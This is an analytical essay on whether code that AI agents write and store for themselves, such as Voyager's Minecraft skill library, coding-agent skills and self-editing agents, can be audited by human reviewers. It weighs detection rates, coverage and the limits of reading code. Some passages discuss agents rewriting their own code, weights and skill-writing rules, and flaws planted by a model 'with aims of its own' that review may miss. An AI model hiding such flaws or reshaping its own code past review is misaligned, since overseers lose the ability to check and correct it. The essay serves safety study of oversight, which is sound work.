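# Can human-readable code written by AI agents be audited?

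## Agent-written code and the claim that it can be inspected

Agent-written code is code that an AI agent writes and then runs, stores or reuses itself. The term excludes code that a programming assistant writes for somebody else's website. An agent here is a language model connected to an ordinary program, the scaffold, which lets the model act. The scaffold describes the situation to the model, carries out what the model proposes, reports the result and repeats the cycle. Some agents save the code that worked and reuse it on later tasks. People can read code, and several research groups consider this a reason to think such agents are safer, or at least easier to check, than agents that learn in other ways.

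An agent can store what it learns in its model's weights or in its scaffold. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what a neural network computes. A large model has billions of them, and a person reading them would learn almost nothing about what the model will do. The scaffold includes prompts, notes, tools and program code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, sort research on self-improving agents by this division and describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

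### How Voyager writes, checks and stores a skill

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is a simple example of the practice. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*VOYAGER*, 2023) built it on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that they could query but whose weights they could not change, so whatever Voyager learns has to be stored outside the model. Most of it is in a skill library of functions that the agent wrote and kept because they worked. Voyager retrieves and combines these functions for later tasks.

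Voyager's loop begins with a prompt for GPT-4 to propose a task. The prompt lists what the character carries, where it stands and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 must answer in one short phrase, such as an instruction to mine three wood logs. The prompt rules out building and planting tasks because Voyager cannot see the screen and so could not confirm the result.

In another call, Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write a JavaScript function that does the task. The prompt includes basic operations that the researchers wrote (`mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `killMob` and so on), the five most relevant functions from the library, and rules that the function must be reusable, have a meaningful name and contain no infinite loops. Voyager then runs the function in the game and collects feedback. Game messages show what is missing, such as the seven more iron ingots the character needs for a chestplate,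 and errors from the JavaScript interpreter identify invalid operations. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and after the error it rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe.

A further GPT-4 call then acts as critic. It receives the task, some hints about it, and the character's state after the run, including inventory, health and position. It returns a verdict of success or failure, with advice if the attempt failed. That advice, the messages and the errors then go into the prompt for the next attempt. After four failed rounds, Voyager drops the task and requests a different one. If the attempt succeeds, the function goes into the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of at most six sentences, under instructions to describe the main function and leave out any helper functions. Voyager stores the function under a numerical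 encoding of that description, so that it can retrieve the function for similar tasks. New functions can call old ones.

No person reads a function before Voyager stores it, and neither does the critic, whose prompt contains the outcome of the run but not the code. In a separate demonstration, people help Voyager build a house and a portal, but they do so by commenting on how the structure looks or breaking the job into steps. In the main loop, a function enters the library after one success in one situation. The critic's instructions also count exceeding the task as success, so a function that does more than Voyager asked can pass. Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the character had beaten a spider. That error discards a working function, and if the critic mistook a failure for a success, Voyager would store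 a broken one.

One of the functions that Wang and colleagues print has a flaw that such a check can miss. `craftWoodenPlanks` looks for a log in the inventory and, if it finds none, calls another function to mine one. It then chooses which planks to craft based on the log it found at the start. If it found none, the variable for that log is still empty after the mining, so the function tries to craft a plank with no name and fails. A run that starts with a log in the inventory doesn't trigger the flaw. Someone who knows JavaScript can find it by reading a dozen or so lines and fix it by making the function check the inventory again after mining.

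### From Minecraft to coding agents

Wang and colleagues call Minecraft safe and harmless, and say that use on physical robots would require people to add safety constraints. The practice has since moved to agents that work on real computers. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format for packaging skills for its Claude models. Each skill is a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts, which the agent can run without first loading their text into the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found some form of skills system in nine of the eleven coding agents whose source code it examined. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted over two million listings on a single marketplace, about four times as many as six months earlier, and reported that 78% of skills contain code.

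People still write most skills, according to *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for having agents write them instead. One agent attempts tasks, a second diagnoses the failures, and a third writes or revises a skill folder, which is kept if the agent scores high enough on separate validation questions. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, does something similar in ordinary use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a second run of the model that reviews recent work in the background and can create, edit or patch the agent's own skill files. When *MerchantBench* (2026) had Hermes agents run a simulated online shop, 17 of 24 runs ended with a skill that the agent had made for itself. Some of these skills contained carefully revised rules, while others had accumulated duplicate notes.

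There is an incentive to let agents write their own skills, because doing so can raise scores or reduce token use. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that its system scored 74.92% without skills, 81.17% with human-written skills and 85.24% with skills it wrote itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did slightly worse with its own skills than with human-written ones (75.5% against 77.8%), but it used little more than half as many tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for model use.

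Other agents edit the program that runs them. The best-known case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own source code around a fixed model. HyperAgents, according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), combines the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it in one program, so the procedure for making changes can also be changed. In Zhang and Li's *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes programs that compute changes to its own weights, and a change takes effect if it raises the score on 500 mathematics problems withheld from the model. In discussing safe self-modification, Zhang and Li note that every accepted edit leaves behind a stored program "that a human can audit or revert". A reader of such a program can learn which layers of the network it alters and by what rule, but not how the altered model will behave differently, because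 that depends on the weights.

### What researchers claim for code

Wang and colleagues call Voyager's skills "interpretable" and give the interpretability of programs as one reason for choosing code. The word describes the format of the skills rather than an experimental result, since their experiments measure how well the agent plays. Alzubi and colleagues likewise contrast their "interpretable" skills with "opaque optimizations", based on a few examples printed in their paper.

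*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) makes the claim about safety most explicitly. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a "meta agent" that designs other agents by writing Python functions. A program tested each design on a set of problems and added it, with its score, to an archive that GPT-4 used as a source of ideas for the next design. Most earlier attempts to automate agent design had changed only the prompts, and a smaller number had represented an agent as a network or graph of components. Hu and colleagues argue that writing the whole agent in code makes its design easier to interpret, because code "is often readable, making debugging easier and enhancing AI safety". They later add that automated design of explicit workflows can reduce the risk of malicious behaviour through "greater controllability and auditability".

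Hu and colleagues also acted on the idea by running all generated code in isolated containers and inspecting it by hand for harmful behaviour. They do not say how many programs they read, how long it took or what they found. Each search ran for 25 or 30 rounds, so the reading was probably manageable. But the experiments measured only accuracy on puzzles, mathematics and reading comprehension. They did not test the plausible claim that code which is "often readable" helps in "enhancing AI safety".

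The claim that agent-written code can be inspected is plausible, and the case for it is better than these short remarks suggest. A reviewer reads the same text that the machine runs, so reading can expose a fault that no test has triggered, as with the planks. A reviewer can also search Voyager's library for `killMob`, which would list every function that calls the attack operation directly, and a second search would find the functions that call those. On a real computer, the same method finds code that deletes files or opens a network connection.

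Versions can be compared too. Alzubi and colleagues keep each version of their agent as a branch in git, a system that records changes to files, and a branch differs from its parent only in its skills and some descriptive data. A reviewer who has checked the parent can start from the changed lines. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study 84,200 skills through 750,898 saved changes. Finally, because the library is written in lines of code, unlike a neural network, a reviewer who dislikes a function can delete or rewrite it and leave the rest as it was.

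Ghiasnezhad Omran, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Muscle Memory for Agents* that assistants should turn users' recurring requests into tested programs, whereas most systems store notes and look them up. They call the behaviour that comes out of stored notes "difficult to audit, regression-test, or version", even though the notes are in plain English, which is easier to read than code. They say this is because the behaviour emerges only when a model interprets the notes alongside everything else in its prompt. If they are right, something can be readable and still hard to audit.

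### The argument in five premises

The papers above leave implicit several steps between the claim that people can read the code and the claim that they will catch what is unsafe in it. The full argument is as follows.

1. Readable code can be understood: a person who can follow the lines can also predict what the code will do in the situations where it will run.
2. The agent's behaviour is in the code.
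3. There is time to read enough of it.
4. Readers notice accidental flaws, meaning behaviour that the author of the code did not aim at.
5. Readers also notice flaws that someone meant them to miss.

Therefore, review catches unsafe behaviour.

Voyager shows where each premise might not hold. The planks function is short, but a function is harder to predict when it calls three others that call more in turn. The library contains the code for fighting a zombie, but GPT-4 decides each time whether to fight one. The loop adds functions as fast as it can produce them, whether or not anyone has read them. On the last two premises, the fault in the planks function was unintentional, and nobody had tried to disguise it. There is no such assurance when an agent installs a skill from a public marketplace, or when the model writing the code might have aims of its own.

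Each premise can be partly true, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose that a share *b* of an agent's unsafe behaviour originates in the code, that reviewers read a share *r* of that code, and that they detect a share *d* of the flaws in what they read. If these shares are independent, review catches *b* × *r* × *d* of the unsafe behaviour. At 80% each, that is about 51%. Review catches more if reviewers read the riskiest code first, and less if an adversary puts the flaw where they are least likely to look. Accidental flaws and sabotage also need separate detection rates, because a reviewer who is good at spotting mistakes may be poor at spotting sabotage. If premise 4 holds and premise 5 fails, review is still useful for code from a well-meaning but careless author, but it gives little protection against a hostile one.

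People often confuse this argument with the claim that code is easier to audit than weights. Weights are so hard to audit that code could be far easier and reviewers could still miss too much of what matters. The comparative claim is relevant to a developer choosing where an agent should keep what it learns. Someone deciding whether a particular agent is safe to run needs the five premises to hold for that agent. Moving an agent's knowledge into code also doesn't end its dependence on weights. Anyone can open Voyager's library, for example, but GPT-4 wrote every function in it.

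## The difference between readable, understandable and auditable code

Researchers who call agent-written code "interpretable" could mean that it is readable, understandable or auditable. Code is readable if a competent person can follow it line by line. It is understandable if a reader can correctly predict what it will do in the situations where it will run. It is auditable if a review that takes a stated amount of effort detects unsafe or unintended behaviour at a rate that is known and high enough.

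Readability depends mostly on the text. Understanding also depends on who is reading and where the code will run, so one person may understand a function that another misjudges. Code is auditable only relative to a particular review, so a claim that it is auditable has to specify which hazards the review looks for, how long it takes and how many misses are tolerable. The case for inspecting agent-written code starts from readability, which is easy to establish, but someone deciding whether to run the agent needs the code to be auditable.

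### Plain lines and wrong predictions

Code can be readable without being understood, as one of Voyager's functions shows. Wang and colleagues print part of the function, which GPT-4 named `craftAcaciaAxe`. Its comments describe making acacia planks and sticks, then combining three planks and two sticks into an axe. One line requests the axe and another posts the chat message "Acacia axe crafted." Someone who has never programmed could follow most of this. But the request fails because Minecraft has no item called an acacia axe. The game has acacia planks, doors and boats, but an axe made from any kind of plank is a "wooden axe".

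`craftAcaciaAxe` is valid JavaScript. To find the fault by reading, a reviewer has to know Minecraft's list of items, which is not in the function. Voyager found it by running the code, because the crafting operation raises an error when it receives an unknown name. In other environments, running the code may not expose a fault. A script that empties a folder runs without an error whether the folder contains temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts.

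*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ordinary software. Four lines of Java fetch the cookies for a web address, log them and attach them to a request. The lines are short and the names sensible, so the usual readability measures would rate them well. Yet a reader who has not used the library can't tell whether `getCookie` might return nothing, raise an error or change something elsewhere. Cookies also often contain login credentials, which the logging line could leak, depending on who can read the log.

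### Size, and the names that make it manageable

Even a reader who knows the environment can only work through so much. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that no type of model is transparent by nature, and questions the common belief that linear models and decision trees are interpretable while neural networks are not. Its strictest test is "simulatability", which means that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Human capacity is limited, so what counts as "reasonable" varies by only a few orders of magnitude, and models easily grow beyond that. A long rule list or a deep decision tree can therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network.

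He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work involved in one prediction. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints, although each case passes through only 20 questions. Similarly, 30 independent `if` statements in sequence create over a billion possible routes through a program, though a reader could trace any one of them in minutes. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore takes more work than investigating a past accident, because the reviewer has to account for every route the agent might take instead of tracing one.

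Programmers can read a program without simulating all of it. They see a call to a function that makes planks, assume that it makes planks, and read on. This is close to what Lipton calls "decomposability", where each part of a model has its own intuitive explanation. He warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, because without those factors vaccination can be a marker for vulnerability. Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks` also depends on context, since it fails unless whatever ran before it left a log in the inventory.

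Reading code in parts also means trusting its names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized that habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the article concentrates on three mistakes by AI researchers, including the "wishful mnemonic", a name that expresses what a programmer hopes a routine does. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a note on an essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, reproduces her quotation of McDermott's example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program `UNDERSTAND`. The researcher has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop `G0034` and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

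Voyager's prompt requires meaningful names, and GPT-4 chooses them before the function has ever run. The name `craftAcaciaAxe` described something that could not happen. The chat message in that function is also a fixed string, so the program would print a success message whenever it reached that line, whatever was in the inventory. A reviewer can apply McDermott's test by replacing each name with a meaningless label and working out from the body what the function does. This is sensible for one important function, but doing it for a large library would lose the effort saved by reading the code in parts.

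Written descriptions don't remove the problem. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions and assertions about them written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should hold, here about the function's result. The participants judged whether each assertion was correct, assuming that the function was. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

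One incorrect assertion accompanied a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, each listed once. The assertion built its expected result from the first list without removing duplicates, so a shared element that appeared twice in that list also appeared twice in the result. Only 10% of the participants who saw the assertion judged it incorrect, although it uses only elementary Python.

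Some assertions came with an explanatory comment in English, but the comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were exact. Comments that left out a condition made participants less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). Voyager's descriptions are also incomplete, because they omit helper functions by design. The experiment's percentages may not carry over to Voyager, since it tested assertions about only 26 small functions, and dense one-line logic may be harder to judge than a typical Voyager skill. The results are still a reason to doubt that adding explanations to a skill library will make reviewers better at judging it.

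### Whether readability scores predict understanding

If readability predicted understanding, a program could score every function in a library and direct reviewers to those they were likely to misjudge. Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether such a score exists. They gave 63 students and professional developers up to eight methods each from a set of 50 Java methods, most between 30 and 70 lines, taken from ten real systems. Participants could consult the surrounding code and the web. Those who said they understood a method then answered three questions about it, such as what a call to another method was for.

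The researchers compared the results with 121 measures, including the code's length and nesting, the quality of its names and comments, the available documentation and the reader's experience. None correlated significantly with the participants' answers, or even with whether they believed they had understood the code. Combining the measures improved the predictions somewhat, but they were still too inaccurate for practical use.

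In the same data, readers often said they understood code but could not answer questions about it correctly. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reanalysed 440 of the evaluations. Readers said they understood the method in 304 cases. They answered all three questions correctly in 77 of those, and at most one correctly in 89. These figures probably overstate the misunderstanding, because readers could no longer see the method when they answered, and some questions asked only what an abbreviation meant. Still, a reviewer saying that a function makes sense is weak evidence that they could predict its behaviour.

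Later work has not found a dependable measure. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes a reanalysis of Scalabrino's data that found a small but significant correlation for combinations of code features. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated a different experiment, using the same code with a new group of students, and did not confirm the original link between code metrics and understanding. De Silva and colleagues' models rarely beat simple baselines at predicting how well people would understand a single snippet. They did better at the simpler task of predicting which of two snippets people in general would find easier, beating the baselines in 96.8% of the configurations tested. A developer could use such a model to choose between two versions of a skill, but it would not show that a reviewer had understood the chosen version.

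Most of this research used code written by people. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written Python from before 2022 with code by GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and three other models on 2,735 tasks. The models' code scored very slightly higher on a program that agreed with human judgements of readability about 77% of the time. The less readable human code often mixed styles or lacked comments, while the less readable model code was often needlessly complicated or had comments that stated the obvious. Models also called outside libraries without explaining them, which is the difficulty in the `getCookie` example.

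Ye and colleagues also compared solutions that passed their tests with solutions that failed and found no significant difference in readability (p = 0.27). Only about 5% of solutions failed, so the comparison could have missed a small effect, but it gives reviewers no reason to treat more readable code as more likely to be correct.

A score computed from the code's text also doesn't account for who is reading it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 people wrote one short Java method alone and another with a language model's help. They then looked for errors planted in both methods and in a third they had never seen. On average, they found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code written with help and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They attributed about 59% of the errors they found in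 their own code to remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code written with help. Nobody has such memories of a function that an agent wrote and stored by itself, so its reviewer starts in the same position as the participants reading the unfamiliar method.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers who misunderstand unfamiliar code usually discover their mistake when they can't get their own change to work. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests doesn't get this warning, and can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis didn't test this argument with an experiment, but it is consistent with the confidence ratings that Kaufman and Murali collected.

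### What a review has to achieve

Since readers are poor judges of their own understanding, a claim that code is auditable needs figures about the review itself. Four of them matter most:

- The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the review flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags.
- Coverage is the share of the code that reviewers actually examine.
- Cost includes both the time spent reading and the time spent following up the flags.

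Suppose a library contains 1,000 functions, of which 5 are hazardous. A reviewer who reads them all, catches 60% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of sound functions will, on average, find 3 of the hazards and raise about 100 false alarms. About one flag in 34 is real, and someone has to examine each flagged function closely to tell which. If that takes an hour per function, the follow-up alone takes more than two working weeks.

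The review reduced the share of hazardous functions from one in 200 to about one in 450 among the roughly 900 functions that the reviewer did not flag. But if a single hazardous function can do serious damage, the reviewer needs to catch all five. If the chance of catching each hazard is independent of the others, the chance of catching all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

| Detection rate | Hazards caught on average | Chance of catching all five |
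|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

The reviewer needs about a 99% chance of catching each hazard to have a 95% chance of catching all five. If the reviewer reads only a random half of the library, the chance of catching each hazard falls from 60% to 30%, and the chance of catching all five falls to about one in 400.

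Adding reviewers helps if they miss different things. Five reviewers who each independently catch 60% of hazards would together catch about 99%. If each also independently flagged 10% of the sound functions, they would raise about 400 false alarms between them. But their results probably wouldn't be independent. An average of 60% could also mean that three of five hazards are obvious and the other two can't be spotted without specific knowledge. If every reviewer lacks that knowledge, they all find the same three, and adding more reviewers raises the cost without catching more hazards. For example, a team in which nobody plays Minecraft would miss the acacia axe however many reviewers it had.

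The definition also requires the detection rate to be known. A review may find nothing because the library is safe or because the reviewer is poor. One way to tell which is to plant flaws, as Oertel and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewer finds. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 99%, a reviewer would have to find 299 out of 299 planted flaws. Even that result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and a reviewer who finds every arithmetic slip may be much worse at finding flaws that somebody disguised. Later sections give measured rates for accidental and hidden flaws.

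Understandable code is not always auditable. A reviewer might be able to predict the behaviour of any function after studying it for an hour, but have only a day to review a thousand of them. Or the reviewer may predict the behaviour correctly without knowing whether it is acceptable. For example, a function that takes iron from the nearest chest is easy to understand, but on a server shared by several players it may be theft. The reviewer can't tell without knowing who owns the chest or what the agent has permission to take.

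An auditor can also check code for a narrow hazard without understanding much of it. For example, searching Voyager's whole library for direct calls to `killMob` takes seconds and doesn't require knowing what any of the functions is for. The search doesn't show when an attack will happen or whether the target is a zombie or a villager. Calling a library auditable therefore makes little sense without specifying what it can be audited for.

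### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can correctly answer the harder questions for every function an agent might write. The theorem applies to any question about what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually finish. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program deletes a file. Someone could then take any program that only performs a calculation and add a final line that deletes a file. The new program would delete the file if and only if the calculation finishes. The detector would therefore reveal whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works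 for other kinds of behaviour.

The theorem applies only to a procedure that must give an answer for every possible program. It leaves open how many particular programs can be verified, and many are easy. Anyone with the list of Minecraft items can establish that `craftAcaciaAxe` will fail. A checker can also return "don't know", or reject everything it can't show to be safe, though it will then reject some sound code. Developers can make checking easier by requiring the agent to write in a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit. Formal proof, which a later section covers, also works on particular programs.

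The theorem also doesn't explain most of the difficulty in reviewing a skill library. The function with thirty `if` statements is decidable if it has no loops and each statement tests a single yes-or-no input. A computer can try all of the roughly one billion combinations, but a person checking one per second would need about 34 years.

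## How much of an agent's behaviour is in its code

Premise 2 of the argument for inspection is that the agent's behaviour is in the code. For Voyager this is only partly true, because five things decide what it does next:

- GPT-4 sets a task.
- A similarity search selects five stored functions. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for the task, and the search looks for functions whose descriptions resemble that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game.
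- GPT-4 writes a new program for the task, which can call the five functions, copy from them or ignore them.
- The stored functions run if the new program calls them.
- The game interface, a JavaScript library called Mineflayer, turns the program's calls into actions in Minecraft.

Only the stored functions and the game interface are ordinary code. The search does simple arithmetic, but a neural network produces the numbers it compares. Wang and colleagues checked 309 searches and found that the right function ranked first in 80.2% of them and in the top five in 96.5%. The search works well, but someone who knew every line of the library couldn't tell from the library alone which five functions the search would give GPT-4, or what GPT-4 would do with them.

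### What Voyager can do without its library

Wang and colleagues ran a test that helps to show how much of Voyager's competence is in its library. They put the character in a new world with an empty inventory and gave Voyager three attempts at each of four new tasks. An attempt failed if it took more than 50 prompting iterations (rounds of GPT-4 writing code). They repeated the test without the library. They also tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that here ran on GPT-4 too, with and without Voyager's library. The table gives the number of successes, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

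| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3/3 (19) | 3/3 (18) | 3/3 (21) | 3/3 (18) | 12/12 |
| Voyager without library | 2/3 (36) | 3/3 (30) | 3/3 (27) | 3/3 (26) | 11/12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1/3 (39) | 1/3 (30) | 0/3 | 2/3 (30) | 4/12 |
| AutoGPT | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/12 |

Without the library, there were no stored skills to review, and the agent still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. It was mostly slower, taking about 30 iterations per task instead of 19. GPT-4 could evidently write most of the code it needed during each task.

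AutoGPT's results suggest that the library holds some competence and that another agent can use it. But with the same library and model, AutoGPT succeeded 4 times and Voyager 12. GPT-4 broke the tasks into sub-goals for both agents, so that step can't explain the gap. Voyager's critic probably explains part of it. The critic used GPT-4 to check the outcome of a sub-goal, whereas AutoGPT treated a sub-goal as complete once its code ran without an error. In a separate experiment, removing the critic cut the number of different items Voyager discovered by 73%.

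With only twelve attempts each, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 74% to 100% for the full agent and from about 62% to almost 100% for the agent without its library, so the single extra failure is no evidence of a difference. AutoGPT's improvement from 0 to 4 successes could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The gap between Voyager without the library and AutoGPT with it is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.009). These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, because the three attempts at each task share that task's difficulty.

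The library also seems to matter more in longer runs. When Voyager started from nothing and had 160 iterations, it made iron tools after an average of 21 iterations with the library and 29 without it. It made diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and in none without it. This is weak evidence too, but it fits what Wang and colleagues observed, that the agent without a library tends to stop making progress in the later stages.

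Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code while GPT-4 still set tasks and checked results. The version that used GPT-4 for all three found 5.7 times as many different items. The difference shows how much a library's contents depend on the model that writes them, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is outside the code, because GPT-3.5 also wrote the functions that went into the library. In another experiment, replacing the task-setter with a random choice among 101 items reduced discoveries by 93%, even though GPT-4 still wrote the code. Many tasks in Minecraft are close to impossible until the character has done easier ones, so the order of tasks matters a great deal, and no stored function contains it.

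### How other agents use their libraries

Some agents hardly use the code they store. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, studied two systems for mathematics: LEGO-Prover, which saves lemmas for computer-checked proofs, and TroVE, which saves Python functions. Both reportedly improved accuracy, but they almost never reused what they had saved. The gains came mainly from correcting failed attempts and comparing several answers to the same problem. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) repeated the analysis of LEGO-Prover with several models. It found no direct reuse, and evidence that the library didn't help even as a reference for related problems. A reviewer who read every lemma in such a library would learn very little about what the system does.

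More recent agents reuse more code. In *SEAR* (2026), language models wrote control programs for simulated robots and passed a library from one task to the next. The finished programs imported 16 to 21% of the modules available to them. The library helped most on tasks the models did poorly without it. It added 25 points on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% alone, and 3 points on the others. The two weakest models gained 33 and 39 points on the hard tasks, and 2 and 4 on the others. So the share of an agent's competence that comes from its code can vary from task to task, and it may shrink when a developer installs a better model without changing the library.

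The share of an agent's behaviour that is in its code can also grow. *SkillDroid* (2026) describes an agent that turns completed tasks into stored skills and runs those skills instead of calling the model again. Over 150 rounds, its model calls fell from 9.2 per round to 4.2, while a version without stored skills stayed at about 11. Premise 2 is much closer to true of this agent than of LEGO-Prover. But late in the experiment, when the instructions had become more varied, the stored skills didn't fit in 20 to 29% of cases, and the agent used the model instead.

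All of the experiments measured success at tasks, so none of these figures gives a value for *b*, the share of unsafe behaviour that originates in the code. Most of an agent's competence could come from its library while most of its dangerous mistakes come from the model, or the reverse.

### A correct function in the wrong place

Some harm can't be clearly attributed to either the code or the model. Imagine that Voyager has a bug-free function called `clearArea` that removes every block within a given distance of the character. It can clear part of a forest to make room for a building, but it will demolish houses if GPT-4 calls it in a village. Someone who reads the function will learn that it can destroy houses, but not where the character will be standing when GPT-4 calls it, or what distance GPT-4 will choose.

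Voyager's real `mineBlock` operation has a milder form of this problem. Given a block name and a number, it finds up to that many matching blocks within 32 blocks of the character and collects them. It doesn't check whether a block is part of a tree or a building, and some village houses in Minecraft have oak logs in their walls. If GPT-4 set the task of mining three logs while the character was near one of those houses, Voyager could take the logs from the house. The critic would probably report success, since its instructions for mining tasks tell it to check only the inventory.

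A reviewer could flag every function that removes blocks, but most of the flags would be false alarms because gathering materials is a large part of what Voyager does. Moving the decision into the code would be more useful. `clearArea` could check for a nearby villager or bed and exit without removing anything if it finds one, and a reviewer could read and test that check. However, the check would protect only the villages that its author had thought of, and only from programs that call `clearArea`.

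An audit of an agent like this has to answer three separate questions:

1. What can the code do?
2. When will the agent call it?
3. What will the agent write next?

An auditor can learn what the code can do by reading the library, to the extent that they can understand it. To learn when the agent will call a function, they have to run the agent in many situations or study records of what it did. Voyager gives the user one chance to intervene before the agent acts. According to the instructions that Wang and colleagues published with the program, a user who runs a finished library on a new task first sees a list of sub-goals from GPT-4 and can have it rewritten if it looks flawed. A user who knew that the character was in a village could reject a sub-goal about clearing the area, but would probably approve "Mine 3 oak logs".

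Records help only if they include the choices that led to an action. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining each component of an agent separately doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. A mistake at one step may have no visible effect at first, but limit the agent's options a few steps later and cause a failure after that. The paper also points out that existing tools don't show which memories an agent retrieved or ignored. It relies on reasoning rather than an experiment, and much of it concerns systems of several agents, but the argument also applies to Voyager. To find out why GPT-4 called `clearArea`, an investigator would need to know which four other functions were in the prompt and whether the search had missed a better one. The problem may get worse as libraries grow. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research in which agents with larger skill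 libraries failed because they selected the wrong skill.

Reading the agent's current library won't show what the agent will write next, even if nothing more is added to the library. In the transfer test, Voyager had a finished library but still needed 18 to 21 iterations per task, and GPT-4 wrote a new program in each iteration. Nobody could have reviewed those programs in advance because they didn't exist yet.

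The quality of the skills agents write also varies a lot with how they write them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three coding agents that wrote skills for themselves before attempting each task. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, although human-curated skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Skill∞* (2026) got much better results on the same benchmark by revising skills after trial runs. Its agent also rewrites the "meta-skill", the instructions it follows when writing skills. It passed 55.9% of tests with the original meta-skill and 60.7% with its own revised version, which was better than with human-curated skills. The revision seems to have been sensible, since it requires evidence that a fix worked before the agent accepts it. But an auditor who had studied the skills written under the old instructions would have had to start again with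 the new skills.

### When the text leaves the behaviour open

The stored functions discussed so far are ordinary programs, but some stored code calls a language model while it runs. In the extreme case, a two-line program could send a description of the situation to a model and then carry out whatever command the model returned. Anyone could understand both lines and still learn almost nothing about what the program would do.

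Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose tested programs as an alternative to stored notes, but only part of these programs' behaviour is in their code. Each is a Python module with a prompt that includes the user's preferences. Some make a single model call, and others go through two or three stages, such as diagnosing a problem, recommending a solution and formatting the answer. A reviewer can read the prompt and check the order of the calls, but the advice comes from the model. The objection that Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues raise against stored notes therefore also applies, in a narrower form, to their programs.

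They test each program before using it, which is a reasonable answer. Among other checks, they try each one on six past scenarios and remove the programs that perform badly. In the final evaluation, one of the programs was triggered in 36 of 90 new scenarios, and a model acting as judge preferred the result to the ordinary assistant's in 32 of them. This evidence about the quality of the answers came from running the programs instead of reading them. It could go out of date if the provider updates the model, even if the code doesn't change. Wang and colleagues found that Voyager performed about as well with a later version of GPT-4, which is reassuring about its overall competence. But two models can collect the same number of items and treat a village quite differently.

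Many skills for coding agents contain no program, or combine a script with instructions in English. Alzubi and colleagues generated a skill with instructions to search exhaustively before settling on an answer, consider other meanings of the search terms and check several sources. When they used it unchanged on a different set of questions, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%. The skill transfers well partly because it leaves the details to the model. A reviewer can judge whether the advice is sound, but can't tell from it which websites the agent will visit or when it will stop searching.

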